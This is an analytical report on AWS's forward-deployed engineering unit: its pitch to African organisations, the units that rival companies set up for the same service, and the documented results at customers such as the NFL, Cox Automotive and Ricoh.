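Jonathan Allen, an AWS executive in residence, presented AWS FDE to African organisations at the AWS summit in Johannesburg on 19 August 2026, seven weeks after the unit's launch. AWS also gave keynote slots to Jyoti Ball, its general manager for sub-Saharan Africa, and to senior technology executives from the banking groups FirstRand and Standard Bank. Both banks are the kind of customer AWS wants for the unit, but the main report of Allen's talk, *$1bn AWS engineering firm to accelerate African AI* (Malinga, 2026), mentions neither.

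### What Allen told African companies

Allen said that the model "could become increasingly relevant" to African companies as they move from trials to systems with measurable results. He added that customers would keep the skills to continue without AWS. Most of his other remarks repeated material from June, including the six customers named in the launch announcement, all of them outside Africa, and the older projects for BMW, Jabil and Lyft.

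Malinga reports no African customer, engineers based in Africa, African budget or start date. The unit may not have needed a start date for Africa, since Amazon had called it a "new global organization" in June. An African company could presumably have asked its account team for a pod the next day. According to Marketing Edge, AWS acknowledged that it was too early to share African case studies. African projects may have begun but not yet produced results, or none may have begun.

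Much of the press coverage repeated the June announcement too. The words Davison attributes to Allen match Francessca Vasquez's announcement almost exactly, including the contrast with "traditional consulting". In Kenya, Capital FM's story (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026) and *New AI push seeks to cut deployment time from months to days* (Njaaga, 2026) covered the unit within three days of the summit. Both quoted the National Football League's chief information officer but no Kenyan company.

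Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology writer, was more sceptical. In *Embedded AI engineers are here* (2026), he warned that the promised speed "will depend heavily on the condition of a customer's data and systems", and called the programme a "powerful route to cloud revenue". Both points apply anywhere, but the first matters more for a company that still keeps many of its records on paper.

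### The African investment figures

Ball told the audience that AWS had invested more than $819 million since 2018, had promised a further $1.5 billion until 2029, and had brought 154 services to its Cape Town region (Malinga, 2026, *AWS puts $2.3bn behind Africa’s cloud, AI future*). The region, a group of data centres that serves the surrounding area, opened in 2020.

These sums pay for cloud infrastructure in South Africa and are separate from the $1 billion for AWS FDE, which is for the whole world. AWS hasn't said what share of the $1 billion, if any, will go to Africa, so the three amounts can't be added up to a $3.3 billion investment in African AI.

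The African pledge is also older than the unit. Semafor reported it in September 2024, and the amounts in rand haven't changed since. The dollar amounts vary, probably because of exchange rates.

| Source | Already invested | Promised by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| CIO Africa's *AWS Investment In Africa To Reach $1.7B By 2029* | R15.6 billion ($874.54 million) | R30.4 billion ($1.7 billion) |
| AWS's *South Africa Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) | R15.6 billion ($819 million) | R30.4 billion ($1.5 billion) |
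| Gibson (2026), in *AI and cloud set to transform Africa* | $890 million | $1.5 billion |

According to AWS's *Amazon Web Services investment in South Africa results in economic ripple effect*, the R15.6 billion covers only 2018 to 2022. AWS has therefore probably spent more than $819 million by now, including some of the "further" $1.5 billion. Spread over the seven years from 2023 to 2029, the pledge comes to about $214 million a year. Amazon plans $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, roughly a thousand times as much.

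A pod needs particular services, such as Bedrock with a suitable AI model and AWS Context for the knowledge graph, so the number of services in Cape Town is a poor guide to whether a pod could work there. A customer should check that each required service is available in Cape Town before agreeing to a 45-day timetable.

### What a pod would need in Nairobi

Suppose a bank in Nairobi wants an agent to check applications for small loans. The nearest full AWS region in Africa is in Cape Town, about 4,100 kilometres away. A signal in a straight glass fibre would take about 41 milliseconds to get there and back, and it takes longer in real cables because their routes are longer. Nobody will notice the delay if the agent needs ten seconds to read an application.

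Data location is a more serious problem. AWS presents its Cape Town region as a way to meet data residency requirements, which keep certain data within a country or area. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, for example, allows companies to send personal data abroad only under certain conditions, such as the person's consent or comparable legal protection at the destination. A South African bank can avoid much of this problem by keeping all its data in Cape Town, but the bank in Nairobi would still be sending its data abroad if it used that region.

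The bank must also find out where the AI model runs. If its records are in Cape Town but the agent sends each application to a model in Europe, the data cross two borders. The bank's lawyers should settle whether this is allowed before the pod arrives, because a refusal in week four could force the engineers to choose another model and repeat their tests.

AWS can also install its own equipment, called an Outpost, on a customer's site. The bank could then keep its most sensitive records in Nairobi while using AWS's tools on them, although an Outpost still relies on a connection to an AWS region.

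Kenya plans to have an AWS Outpost at Konza Technopolis, a new technology city. The Technopolis Development Authority, the government agency responsible for the city, signed an agreement with AWS in August. Omelo (2026) reported the agreement in *Konza, Amazon Partner to drive Kenya's digital transformation* six days before the Johannesburg summit. According to ITWeb Africa's *AWS, Konza team up on hybrid cloud infrastructure*, the work covers business development, skills training, technology and support for start-ups. AWS will provide "technical leadership" for the Outpost and set up a centre for start-ups. Start-ups will also receive AWS credits, and public institutions will get help with moving to the cloud.

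Konza's first phase is complete, and at least 30 companies work there, according to Kenya News Agency's *Konza Technopolis records major progress as Silicon Savannah takes shape* (2026). But The Standard describes AWS's role as overseeing the "establishment" of the Outpost, so it was still only planned in August. ITWeb Africa gives no opening date or cost, and doesn't connect the agreement with AWS FDE. The bank wouldn't have to wait for Konza, because AWS has offered Outposts in Kenya since 2022, according to Sharp Daily.

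If the loan agent works, people in small towns will want to use it too. Many Africans still struggle with basic connectivity (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Satellite is 'game-changer' for Africa, says Amazon SA CEO*), and Amazon hopes to sell them satellite internet. Until they have a reliable connection, the bank would need a service that works by text message or lets a branch send applications later.

### Engineers to take over the system

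Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told the Johannesburg summit, "We have the infrastructure and the skills", Gibson reported. But AWS had called South Africa's digital skills gap "both our greatest challenge and most significant opportunity" in an earlier article on IT-Online.

Ball said that AWS had trained a million Africans in cloud and AI skills. Reframed objects that "trained" can mean anything from a two-hour introduction to a full certification, and that AWS doesn't report how many trainees found jobs. The bank needs only three or four engineers who can repair a loan agent at night, but an introductory course won't produce them. It may also struggle to keep them, because foreign companies that hire remotely and pay in dollars will want to hire an engineer who has spent 45 days beside an AWS pod.

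AWS has engineers in the region. Starting in 2004, a team in Cape Town created EC2, AWS's service for renting out computing power. In 2025 AWS advertised for consultants in South Africa to lead customers' projects, according to AWS's *Senior Delivery Consultant*. AWS could therefore staff at least part of a pod locally. If it sent people from Europe instead, they could work remotely on the days they weren't in Nairobi, with a time difference of an hour or two. Engineers in Seattle would be ten hours behind in summer, so they would struggle to answer questions the same day.

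### Dollar prices and local wages

AWS has not published what African customers would pay for a pod. If the price is in dollars, a customer that earns rand or shillings would pay more when its currency weakens, even if the price is fixed to protect it from delays. AWS and CIO Africa give different dollar figures for the same R15.6 billion, implying exchange rates of about 19.0 and 17.8 rand to the dollar. At those rates, a $350,000 pod would cost R6.7 million or R6.2 million.

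Customers still have bills to pay after the engineers leave. *AWS re:Invent* (Goldstuck, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said at re:Invent in December that unpredictable AI bills were holding back the use of agents. For African customers, changes in exchange rates could make those bills even harder to predict.

Lower wages may be an even larger obstacle, because a pod is worth less where the labour it replaces is cheap. Suppose the loan agent does the work of 20 clerks, and a clerk costs $60,000 a year in Ohio and $9,000 in Nairobi (both figures are invented). Ignoring the cost of running the agent, an American bank would save $1.2 million a year and recover a pod's cost of $270,000 in less than three months. A Kenyan bank would save $180,000 a year and need 18 months.

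AWS credits would cover only a tiny part of the cost of a pod. From 2018 to 2022, AWS's start-up programme gave more than 2,600 South African companies access to over R340 million in credits. That averages about R130,000 (around $7,000) each, enough to run a small agent for a while.

An African company has a better reason to buy an agent if the agent lets it serve people it previously couldn't afford to serve. Ball described a South African financial technology firm that uses AI to check the identities of customers in the informal retail economy, where manual checks had cost too much. For the Nairobi bank, a $40 loan might be unprofitable if a clerk spends an hour on it but worthwhile if an agent spends ten seconds. The gain would then come from new loans instead of saved wages, so it could be large even where wages are low.

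### The argument that Africa can skip a stage

In Johannesburg, Ball mainly argued that Africa could "leapfrog", or skip stages that richer countries went through. In 1990 South Africa had four million phone connections for 40 million people. It now has more than two per person, mostly because people bought mobile phones without waiting for copper lines. Many Africans also began using mobile money without first having a bank account. Ball expects AI to follow the same pattern. She cited Mastercard's forecast of a $16.5 billion African AI market by 2030. She also cited an estimate, which Malinga traces to the International Monetary Fund, that AI could raise the continent's GDP by four percentage points if countries prepare for it first.

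The Institute for Security Studies' *Leapfrogging* argues that skipping stages can narrow Africa's infrastructure gap, but only if the continent invests in electricity and broadband. Mobile phones removed the need for copper lines, but data centres and AI agents still need electricity.

In *Frontier or backwater?*, Agwaibor questions the mobile-money comparison, replying to another writer who had used it. He argues that African innovation is often a "survival strategy, not one designed for scale", and that the continent's most successful technology companies largely adapt models proven in the West. Ball's best counterexample is Aerobotics, a Cape Town company that uses AI and images from drones, satellites and phones to monitor the health of 65 million trees. It has expanded to 18 countries, including the United States. One company doesn't settle the dispute, but Aerobotics shows that an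 African AI product can sell abroad.

Critics of Ball's comparison could also point out that phone users never have to repair the network. AWS FDE asks its customers to run and extend their systems themselves, so skilled staff matter much more than they did for the spread of mobile phones.

Ball's argument still partly applies to AWS FDE. The American-style insurer with the burst-pipe claims needs weeks to connect an agent to its thirty-year-old mainframe, but a five-year-old insurer in Kampala that has always kept all its records in the cloud has no mainframe to connect. Ball said an East African insurance company had taken a product from concept to production in 20 days with an AI agent and Amazon's technology, less than half the time AWS allows for a pod. Malinga doesn't name the company or credit AWS FDE, and the product may have been simpler than a claims agent.

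But the unit is mainly for organisations with important processes to automate, especially in finance and government, and many of these have old systems. Young companies with little old software are best placed to skip a stage, but they may also have the least need for a pod.

### September to December 2026

No African customer or partner of AWS FDE seems to appear in news coverage from September to early December. A project could still exist, because many companies don't publicise work on their internal systems, and a 45-day engagement that began in October would only just have finished.

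An African company may find a local consulting firm easier to hire than the AWS unit. AWS extended the model to partners in July, but the published agenda for AWS's *Partner Summit Johannesburg*, held the day before Allen's talk, lists no session on it. The sessions covered partner programmes, using AI agents to move old software to the cloud, and the technical foundations for running agents. One keynote speaker, who runs an AWS centre for consulting partners worldwide, may have mentioned the unit.

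South African firms were already selling similar help before Allen arrived. In June, CloudZA and AWS brought business leaders together to discuss running agents at scale, according to TechCentral's *CloudZA and AWS chart the road from AI pilots to production* (2026). On the day AWS launched its unit, TechCentral's *LSD Open rewrites the maths of cloud modernisation* (2026) advertised an AWS-backed sprint that promises to replace months of planning with "days of shipping". CloudZA and LSD Open wrote these articles themselves, and neither service is part of AWS FDE. A local firm may charge in rand and can come back when something breaks, so a South African company should get a quote from one before it asks AWS for a pod.

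## How rival companies set up the same service

Between 4 May and 15 July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS and Microsoft committed about $9 billion to putting engineers inside customers' organisations, by Forrester's count. AWS's $1 billion is the smallest of the four commitments. But OpenAI will spend part of its $4 billion on buying other firms, and some of Microsoft's $2.5 billion may be salaries it was already paying, so the totals don't reliably show how many engineers each company will send. Ownership matters more to a customer, because it affects how a unit makes money and what its engineers have an incentive to recommend.

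### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI launched its unit on 11 May as a new company with more than $4 billion in initial investment. The private equity firm TPG leads a group of 19 outside backers, including SoftBank, Goldman Sachs, the Spanish bank BBVA, McKinsey and Capgemini, but OpenAI keeps majority ownership and control (OpenAI, 2026). A typical project starts by studying where AI would be most valuable. The customer's managers then help choose a few workflows, and the engineers connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and software. The investment and consulting firms behind the company sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which gives it many potential customers.

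OpenAI got many of its first deployment engineers by buying their employers. At the launch it agreed to buy Tomoro, a firm of about 150 specialists that had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July it agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, bringing its total to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

After the Northslope deal, OpenAI's unit was still choosing its first customers and planned to favour companies that had long worked with OpenAI, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, 赵's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI was also lending the unit some of its in-house engineers, who usually work in groups of one to five and stay with a customer for months or even years.

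The best-documented result comes from that in-house team. BBVA's staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer suggested adding agents to check the other agents' work. The tool's accuracy rose from below 60 percent to 80 percent. BBVA has invested in the Deployment Company, so it has a reason to speak well of OpenAI's engineers. BBVA also reported good results from AWS Context. The tests may have been quite different, so the results can't be used to rank the two suppliers, but they show that a large customer can work with both.

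OpenAI has since turned to consulting firms for more capacity. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reported that IBM agreed in August to deploy OpenAI's services with help from OpenAI-trained engineers. By November OpenAI had also hired several executives who had run partner sales and programmes at AWS and Google Cloud.

### Ode with Anthropic

Anthropic announced its venture on 4 May with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, which also backs OpenAI's company. The investors committed $1.5 billion. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), the venture is for mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. Consulting firms such as Accenture and Deloitte continue to lead Anthropic's work with the largest companies.

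The venture took the name Ode with Anthropic on 15 July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describes it as a standalone company built on Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May, together with engineers from Anthropic. Fractional's founders run it. In August Ode bought another services firm, Casper Studios (Millward, 2026). The two firms had already worked together for Sphera, a software company. Ode says they reduced "bottlenecks" there by 70 percent, but it's unclear how these were counted.

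More is public about Ode's prices than about those of its rivals, thanks to a November report in The Information. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French summary of that report, gives these terms:

- Ode has several dozen customers, about half of which belong to its investors.
- Most pay a fixed fee, and fewer than 10 percent also pay a bonus for results.
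- Customers own the software and can resell it without paying Ode.

One customer, LogicGate, sells software for managing risk. It paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars for an agent that cut the time needed to set up a new client from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate now sells the agent to other companies. Anthropic offers less generous terms for its own engineers' work. It wants to keep the software they write and license it to the customer, and some companies have refused.

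Ode wants more customers to pay for results, usually measured by one division's profits. It negotiates these bonuses after the customer has signed, when an early phase of the project has produced some data. This timing is awkward for the customer, which has already chosen its supplier. But Ode and LogicGate could hardly have set a target before they knew that setting up a client took 120 days.

A smaller competitor, Hyde, has gone further, with nearly half of its contract revenue depending on results such as car sales. It also charges a recurring fee for its platform. Hyde sends two engineers for about four weeks, which comes to about 40 days of work, at most a quarter of what an AWS pod supplies. Small projects with easily counted results are probably the easiest to price by results.

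Anthropic is also planning a European consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm. It should open by the end of 2026, with offices in London and Berlin, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). To ease the shortage of engineers, Anthropic announced in October a $100 million programme to train 10,000 of them at its customers and partners by the end of 2027.

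### Microsoft's Frontier Company

Microsoft announced the Frontier Company on 2 July, two days after AWS announced its unit. It committed $2.5 billion and 6,000 people, whom it calls "industry and engineering experts". Their job is to design AI systems with customers, put them into use and keep improving them. Microsoft's slogan for the service is "No Pilots. Scale from Day One", whereas AWS's service includes 45 hours of prototyping.

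Despite its name, the Frontier Company is part of Microsoft. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’*, reports that it seems to be a makeover of Microsoft's consulting arm, its cloud architects and some other groups. Foley counts salespeople among the 6,000 and couldn't determine whether the $2.5 billion was new money. That sum is about $417,000 per person, which would cover the whole staff for about a year if an engineer costs about $400,000 a year, as assumed earlier for AWS. Microsoft must therefore be counting on fees, other budgets, or extra use of its products.

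Microsoft has good reason to want that extra use. It has spent billions on data centres, and its AI assistant, Copilot, is "far from becoming ubiquitous" in business, according to Estrada and Herrera's *Microsoft’s next big bet isn’t on a model* (2026). Four days after the launch, Microsoft announced about 4,800 job cuts, mostly in its Xbox games business and commercial sales. Microsoft said in *The latest in our company transformation* that the changes in its commercial business built on the Frontier announcement.

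Microsoft named the London Stock Exchange Group, Land O'Lakes, Unilever and Novo Nordisk as early customers. For the exchange group, Microsoft's engineers added a tool that answers finance professionals' questions using databases and documents. Microsoft claimed "measurable outcomes" for all four customers but gave no measurements. The unit has attracted little public reporting since July.

### Google Cloud and Salesforce

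Google Cloud relies mainly on other firms' engineers. On 22 April, Google Cloud (2026) announced a $750 million fund for its 120,000 partners. Bloomberg's *Google Sets Up $750 Million Fund for Consultants to Adopt AI* (2026) reports that Google will spend the money over 12 months. The fund pays for training, prototypes and teams of Google's own forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside consulting firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. Channel Dive reports that Google has also promised to hire more of these engineers.

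Google shares with its partners the cost of a first version that runs on the customer's real data, then pays them incentives when the system goes live and when people start using it, according to CRN's *Google's $750 Million Partner Fund Targets AI Agent Era Channel Paradigm Shift*. One Google executive described a plan for 90-day "sprints", twice as long as AWS's. Partners helped bring in about 80 percent of Google Cloud's additional revenue, so Google has good reason to keep them happy, but it can still lose them. Northslope was one of the firms due to start a practice around Google's Gemini models, and OpenAI agreed to buy it 11 weeks later.

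Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, promised in March to fund a team of 1,000 deployment specialists. In April Salesforce (2026) added a network of more than 30 partner firms to help customers use Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. These firms had already delivered a third of all successful Agentforce projects, and Salesforce bases their incentives on whether agents reach production.

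In a company talk, Salesforce described pods of one strategist and two engineers, about half the size of an AWS pod. The split between the two roles resembles Palantir's division between Echoes and Deltas. Salesforce's engineers also stay after launch to watch the agent and fix faults that appear only in use, so at the insurer with the burst-pipe claims, they might still be there when the first complaints arrived.

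### The terms compared

| Unit | Announced in 2026 | Money | Owner | Staff | Models and platform | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS FDE | 30 June | $1 billion | Amazon | AWS engineers, often with partners' | Several makers' models, on AWS | Fixed price based on outcomes |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | 11 May | Over $4 billion | OpenAI (majority) and outside investors | Tomoro, Northslope and engineers lent by OpenAI | OpenAI's models | Not announced at launch |
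| Ode with Anthropic | 4 May, named 15 July | $1.5 billion | Anthropic and outside investors | Fractional AI, Casper Studios and Anthropic engineers | Claude | Mostly fixed fees, with a few bonuses |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | 2 July | $2.5 billion | Microsoft | 6,000 Microsoft employees | Several makers' models, on Microsoft's platform | Not announced at launch |
| Google Cloud partner fund | 22 April | $750 million | Google | Google engineers and consulting firms | Gemini, on Google Cloud | Partners charge customers; Google pays part of the cost |
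| Salesforce | March; partner network in April | Not announced | Salesforce | A planned 1,000 specialists and over 30 partner firms | Agentforce | Not announced at launch |

The table shows that Google announced its embedded engineers almost ten weeks before AWS did, which conflicts with Constantin's description of Amazon as "the first cloud giant to copy" Palantir's approach. Constantin's own publication, The Next Web, covered Google's fund at the time in *Google puts $750 million behind the consultants it needs* (2026).

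The claim is defensible in a narrower form. AWS was probably the first of the three largest cloud companies to give a dedicated unit and budget to putting its own engineers directly into customers' teams, although Microsoft followed within two days. Google's engineers were to support consulting firms. None of the three companies was new to the work. Microsoft already had consultants, and AWS was using the title "forward-deployed engineers" in 2025.

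### What each owner gains

AWS, Microsoft and Google can all afford to undercharge for engineers if customers' later cloud spending makes up the difference. Lane Shelton, an adviser at Foley's firm, expects Microsoft to do this, as it did when it helped customers move to its cloud. Shelton says "free deployment is the customer acquisition cost". The insurer might therefore get a cheap claims agent from any of the three, but the engineers would have little reason to suggest a design that uses less computing.

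Investors in a services company can't rely on cloud bills for their return, so it has to come from the services. Suppose Ode's investors put in the whole $1.5 billion and want 15 percent a year, Ode keeps 20 cents of each dollar it charges, and an average project is priced at $3 million. To earn the investors $225 million a year, Ode would need about $1.1 billion in annual fees, or about 375 projects a year, far more than several dozen customers are likely to order. Ode therefore has a reason to charge full price and, since engineers are scarce, to prefer large projects.

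Some investors also own the customers, which gives them another way to make money. Suppose Blackstone owns an accounting firm, and Ode builds it an agent for $3 million that adds $2 million to its yearly profit. If a buyer would pay 12 times the firm's profit, the firm is now worth $24 million more. Blackstone would gain even if Ode made nothing on the project. This may explain why Blackstone's staff rejected a proposal, reported by Le Fil IA, for Ode to buy stakes in its customers. A stake in the accounting firm would have given Ode part of that $24 million.

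Anthropic and OpenAI also gain when customers use their models. This incentive is weak on a small project. If the insurer spends 40 cents on Claude for each of its 30,000 burst-pipe claims, Anthropic receives at most $12,000 a year, compared with a fee in the millions. The incentive is much stronger when a company's agents write software all day. Suppose Blackstone owns such a company, which could replace $5 million of Claude use with a cheaper model for $1 million. Blackstone would want to save the $4 million, but Anthropic would lose $5 million in sales. Ode's engineers would have to advise the company while working for both Blackstone and Anthropic.

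Forrester argues that model makers use embedded engineers to make agents more effective, while cloud companies use them to increase consumption. These aims are compatible, since a customer whose Claude agent works well will probably pay for more Claude usage. OpenAI argues that its engineers can design systems for models it hasn't released yet. That could be valuable to customers, but it also helps keep them using OpenAI until those models arrive.

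### How AWS handles the choice of model

AWS gets paid through Bedrock whether the insurer picks an Anthropic model or an OpenAI one. AWS did not explain at the unit's launch how a pod should choose between them, and Brian Mitchell's comments to Constellation Research suggest that the company considers the choice secondary.

AWS has an advantage over Ode and the OpenAI Deployment Company because it sells both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A pod could run the same 200 old claims through a Claude model and an OpenAI model and recommend whichever gives better value. AWS has no such advantage over Microsoft, which offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Microsoft has been more explicit than AWS about offering a choice, writing at its launch that customers shouldn't have to depend on one model "any more than they should be locked into a single technology vendor". Microsoft's engineers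 still build on its own platform, as AWS's do on AWS.

AWS isn't completely neutral either. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and AWS may earn more from an expensive model than from a cheap one. It also has less reason to recommend a model available only from another cloud company. A customer that has already chosen Claude may do better with Ode, whose engineers specialise in it and can ask Anthropic's staff for help.

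AWS can also make money when a rival does the engineering. If Ode builds an agent that uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS gets the cloud revenue without paying for a pod. The same can happen with OpenAI, whose recent partners include AWS (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). Justin Copie, who runs Innovative Solutions, the AWS partner in Rochester, said that OpenAI wants partners to learn its technology as cloud companies offer it, according to a November report (Haranas, 2026, *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud*).

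Whichever supplier it hires, the insurer can protect itself by asking for the accuracy and cost of at least two models tested on its own claims. It should also keep the test, because a better or cheaper model may well come out before the 45 days are over.

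## What customers have got so far

AWS named six customers when it launched the unit: the NFL, the NBA, Cox Automotive, the Allen Institute, Southwest Airlines and Ricoh. The NFL, Cox and Ricoh are using AI systems, and some of the results are good. But the best-documented projects began before AWS created the unit, and most of the credit belongs to the Generative AI Innovation Center or to the customers' own engineers.

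### The NFL's fantasy football assistant

In fantasy football, fans choose real players for imaginary teams and score points based on how those players perform each week. The NFL's Fantasy AI assistant answers questions such as which of two quarterbacks to play on Sunday. Only paying NFL+ Premium subscribers can use it.

In Amazon's launch announcement, Gary Brantley, the NFL's chief information officer, credited AWS FDE with the assistant. The NFL had earlier credited the Innovation Center, and the project began in June 2025, a year before the unit existed. AWS merged the center into the unit, so crediting the unit is fair, but the assistant isn't evidence of what the extra $1 billion has added.

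The fullest account is *AWS re:Invent 2025 -NFL Fantasy AI*, Kazuya's machine transcript of a talk by two AWS engineers and the NFL's Mike Band. Band, who manages research at the league's Next Gen Stats group, said the NFL had an idea but no design or list of requirements, and the season was two months away. Subscribers were using the assistant eight weeks later. AWS's showcase project therefore took 56 days, within the 45 to 90 days that AWS now quotes.

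The assistant is an agent that decides which statistics it needs, fetches them, and repeats this until it can answer. The engineers' first difficulty was the data, because Next Gen Stats has hundreds of fields, and "snaps" alone can mean a count, a share or a ratio. The engineers asked NFL analysts which numbers they use for which questions and recorded the answers in a dictionary for the agent. This cut the text the agent had to read at the start by 70 percent.

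They also gave the agent too many narrow tools at first. Six tools supplied different kinds of player projections, so the agent made many small requests and received the data in fragments. A broader tool let it retrieve projections for several players and time periods at once.

When asked for the best wide receiver to pick up for week 10, the agent gave a good answer and passed every test, but it used 1.3 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers usually charge for AI models. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the answer would cost almost $4. The engineers had told the agent to be thorough, so it looked up every receiver in the league, although fans seldom consider more than ten. The engineers found the waste only because they had logged each step, and they then limited how much data the agent could request.

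The NFL and AWS say the finished assistant begins most answers within five seconds and completes 95 percent within 30. Storing recent data for follow-up questions doubled the number of questions it could handle and cut its cost by 45 percent. In testing, the NFL's fantasy expert approved 90 percent of the answers. Subscribers asked 10,000 questions in the first month, and the NFL recorded no incidents.

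If the approval rate stayed the same after launch, about 1,000 of those answers would have failed the expert's test. Both figures can be true, since the league was mainly worried about incidents such as the assistant giving betting advice, which it had blocked. Users also had no way to rate answers at launch, so some complaints may never have reached the NFL.

Band showed that the assistant could write much the same paragraph about one running back as a human analyst had. He hopes it will help his team produce ten times as much. But neither he nor AWS compared its advice with that of an ordinary chatbot or the league's existing projections. This would be easy, because when a fan asks which of two players to use, the NFL knows by Monday night which one scored more points. It could check thousands of recommendations each season.

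To meet the deadline, the team left out conversation history, links to users' own fantasy leagues, feedback and personal preferences. It also added a temporary fallback to a second AI model for when the first is overloaded. AWS's Michael Butler expects to replace this fallback. The unfinished work is a good test of AWS's promise to make customers self-sufficient, because the NFL's engineers will have shown they can extend the system if they complete it without AWS.

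### NFL IQ

The NFL's other example, NFL IQ, covers the months between seasons, when teams trade players and choose new ones in the draft. It combines thousands of "mock drafts", which are analysts' predictions of the teams' choices, with data on each team's players and needs. It was available by early March 2026, according to AWS News Feed's *Inside NFL IQ* (2026), so it also predates the unit.

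Fans can ask NFL IQ's assistant who their team might pick if its favourite player has already been taken. AWS's *How NFL Next Gen Stats Built the NFL IQ AI Assistant* describes how league staff added data sources one at a time and checked that each improved the answers. It credits Amazon Quick, AWS's office assistant, and gives no figures for the NFL assistant's accuracy or use.

The NFL should be able to compare the 2026 version with two earlier ones, Combine IQ and Draft IQ, which attracted 288,000 and 853,000 visitors in 2025, according to AWS News Feed (2025). Draft IQ already had a chatbot, which AWS called the league's first for the public. The NFL could therefore publish how many more people used the 2026 version and how many of its predictions were right. Brantley said that fans' engagement with the new products was "measurable from day one" but gave no measurements.

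Kerravala (2026), an outside analyst, thinks the NFL has created a model for any industry with complicated data, and that regional managers should be able to ask questions about their supply chains as fans do about the draft. The technology may well transfer, but a manager who trusts a bad forecast may end up with a warehouse full of unsold goods, while a fan loses nothing if a mock draft is wrong. Kerravala also drew on an explanation from Ari Entin, the AWS sports marketer who wrote AWS's own article about the assistant, so the two accounts aren't independent.

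### Cox Automotive and Ricoh

Cox Automotive, which owns Autotrader and Kelley Blue Book, considered 57 ideas for agents and put 17 into production in under a year, according to AWS's *How Cox Automotive launched AI agents at scale using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. In December 2025, Kell put the number in production at 20.

One of these agents, FleetMate, prepares repair estimates for truck fleets in 30 minutes, down from between eight and 48 hours. Cox built the first version in four days. When a customer's policy change threatened to increase the number of estimates tenfold, the agent handled the increase without a matching rise in cost. The shorter turnaround is valuable to a company whose truck is off the road, but it probably overstates the labour saved, because an estimate that took 20 hours may have spent 19 of them waiting for someone to start it. A buyer would also want to know how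 often a mechanic has to correct the agent's estimates.

Cox's other results are less certain. In a small pilot, an agent that writes to car buyers got more than three times as many replies. Based on a pilot, Cox also expects a second agent to save 17,000 hours of work, equal to about eight full-time jobs if the figure is yearly. Cox also halved its "technical debt", the accumulated work of fixing old software, but there is no standard unit for measuring it.

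AWS's case study promotes AgentCore, its service for running agents, and doesn't mention embedded engineers. Brian Mitchell told Constellation Research that AWS engineers had worked at Cox. Kell described one such occasion in the summer of 2025, when about 100 people from the two companies met at Cox's office and split into six teams, each of which developed an idea. All six ideas were in pilot with customers by December. The number now in production would be better evidence of how well the method works than the number that entered pilot.

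Cox comes closest to showing that a customer can continue on its own. Its teams had no experience with agents but built a working application in a month, and it has written its own standards for building more. But Cox has more than 500 data scientists. A company with that many specialists was always likely to become self-sufficient, so its success is weak evidence that a much smaller business, such as a car dealer with two developers, could do the same.

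Ricoh provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. Its American healthcare business sorts documents and extracts information from them for clients. Setting up each new client used to take 40 to 60 hours of custom engineering over four to six weeks, according to ZenML's *Scalable Intelligent Document Processing with Multi-Tenant Serverless Architecture* (2026). It now takes two or three days with a reusable system based on an AWS kit. *How Ricoh built a scalable intelligent document processing solution on AWS*, by Ricoh employees Jacobson and Fulek, puts the reduction in engineering hours at more than 90 percent, which would leave at most four to six hours per client.

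These numbers are useful because Ricoh repeats the same task for each client and knows how long it took before. Each new client is also a small test of whether Ricoh can use the system without help. The widely quoted sevenfold increase in capacity, from 10,000 to 70,000 documents a month, is a projection. A hospital would also care about errors, because filing a test result under the wrong patient is worse than filing it slowly.

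### Southwest Airlines, the Allen Institute and the NBA

Southwest announced a large partnership with AWS two weeks before the unit's launch. Amazon (2026) reported that the airline, which runs mostly on its own data centres, plans to move to AWS by 2028, and that more than 2,700 of its developers use Kiro, AWS's coding agent. Southwest is also adopting AI-DLC, the development method that the pods use. The number of developers shows that the tools are popular, but it doesn't measure whether Southwest's website works better or costs less. AWS will probably earn far more from Southwest's move to its cloud than it spends on any pod.

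The best-measured AI project at Southwest involved embedded engineers from Salesforce, an AWS competitor. The airline began introducing the resulting assistant for travellers in November 2025. By September it had taken part in more than two million interactions and resolved 45 percent of eligible inquiries without a person, according to Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026). Salesforce projects savings of $6 million a year, seven times the investment, which implies a cost of roughly $860,000.

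Salesforce chose this example too, and its claim that customer satisfaction rose by 900 percent is hard to believe. On a scale of 1 to 10, a tenfold increase would mean that every customer went from the worst score to the best, so Salesforce must be measuring something else. Still, a buyer can learn more from a resolution rate after ten months than from a launch date. A senior technology consultant at Southwest also praised Salesforce's engineers for keeping the airline's staff involved, which is what AWS promises its own customers.

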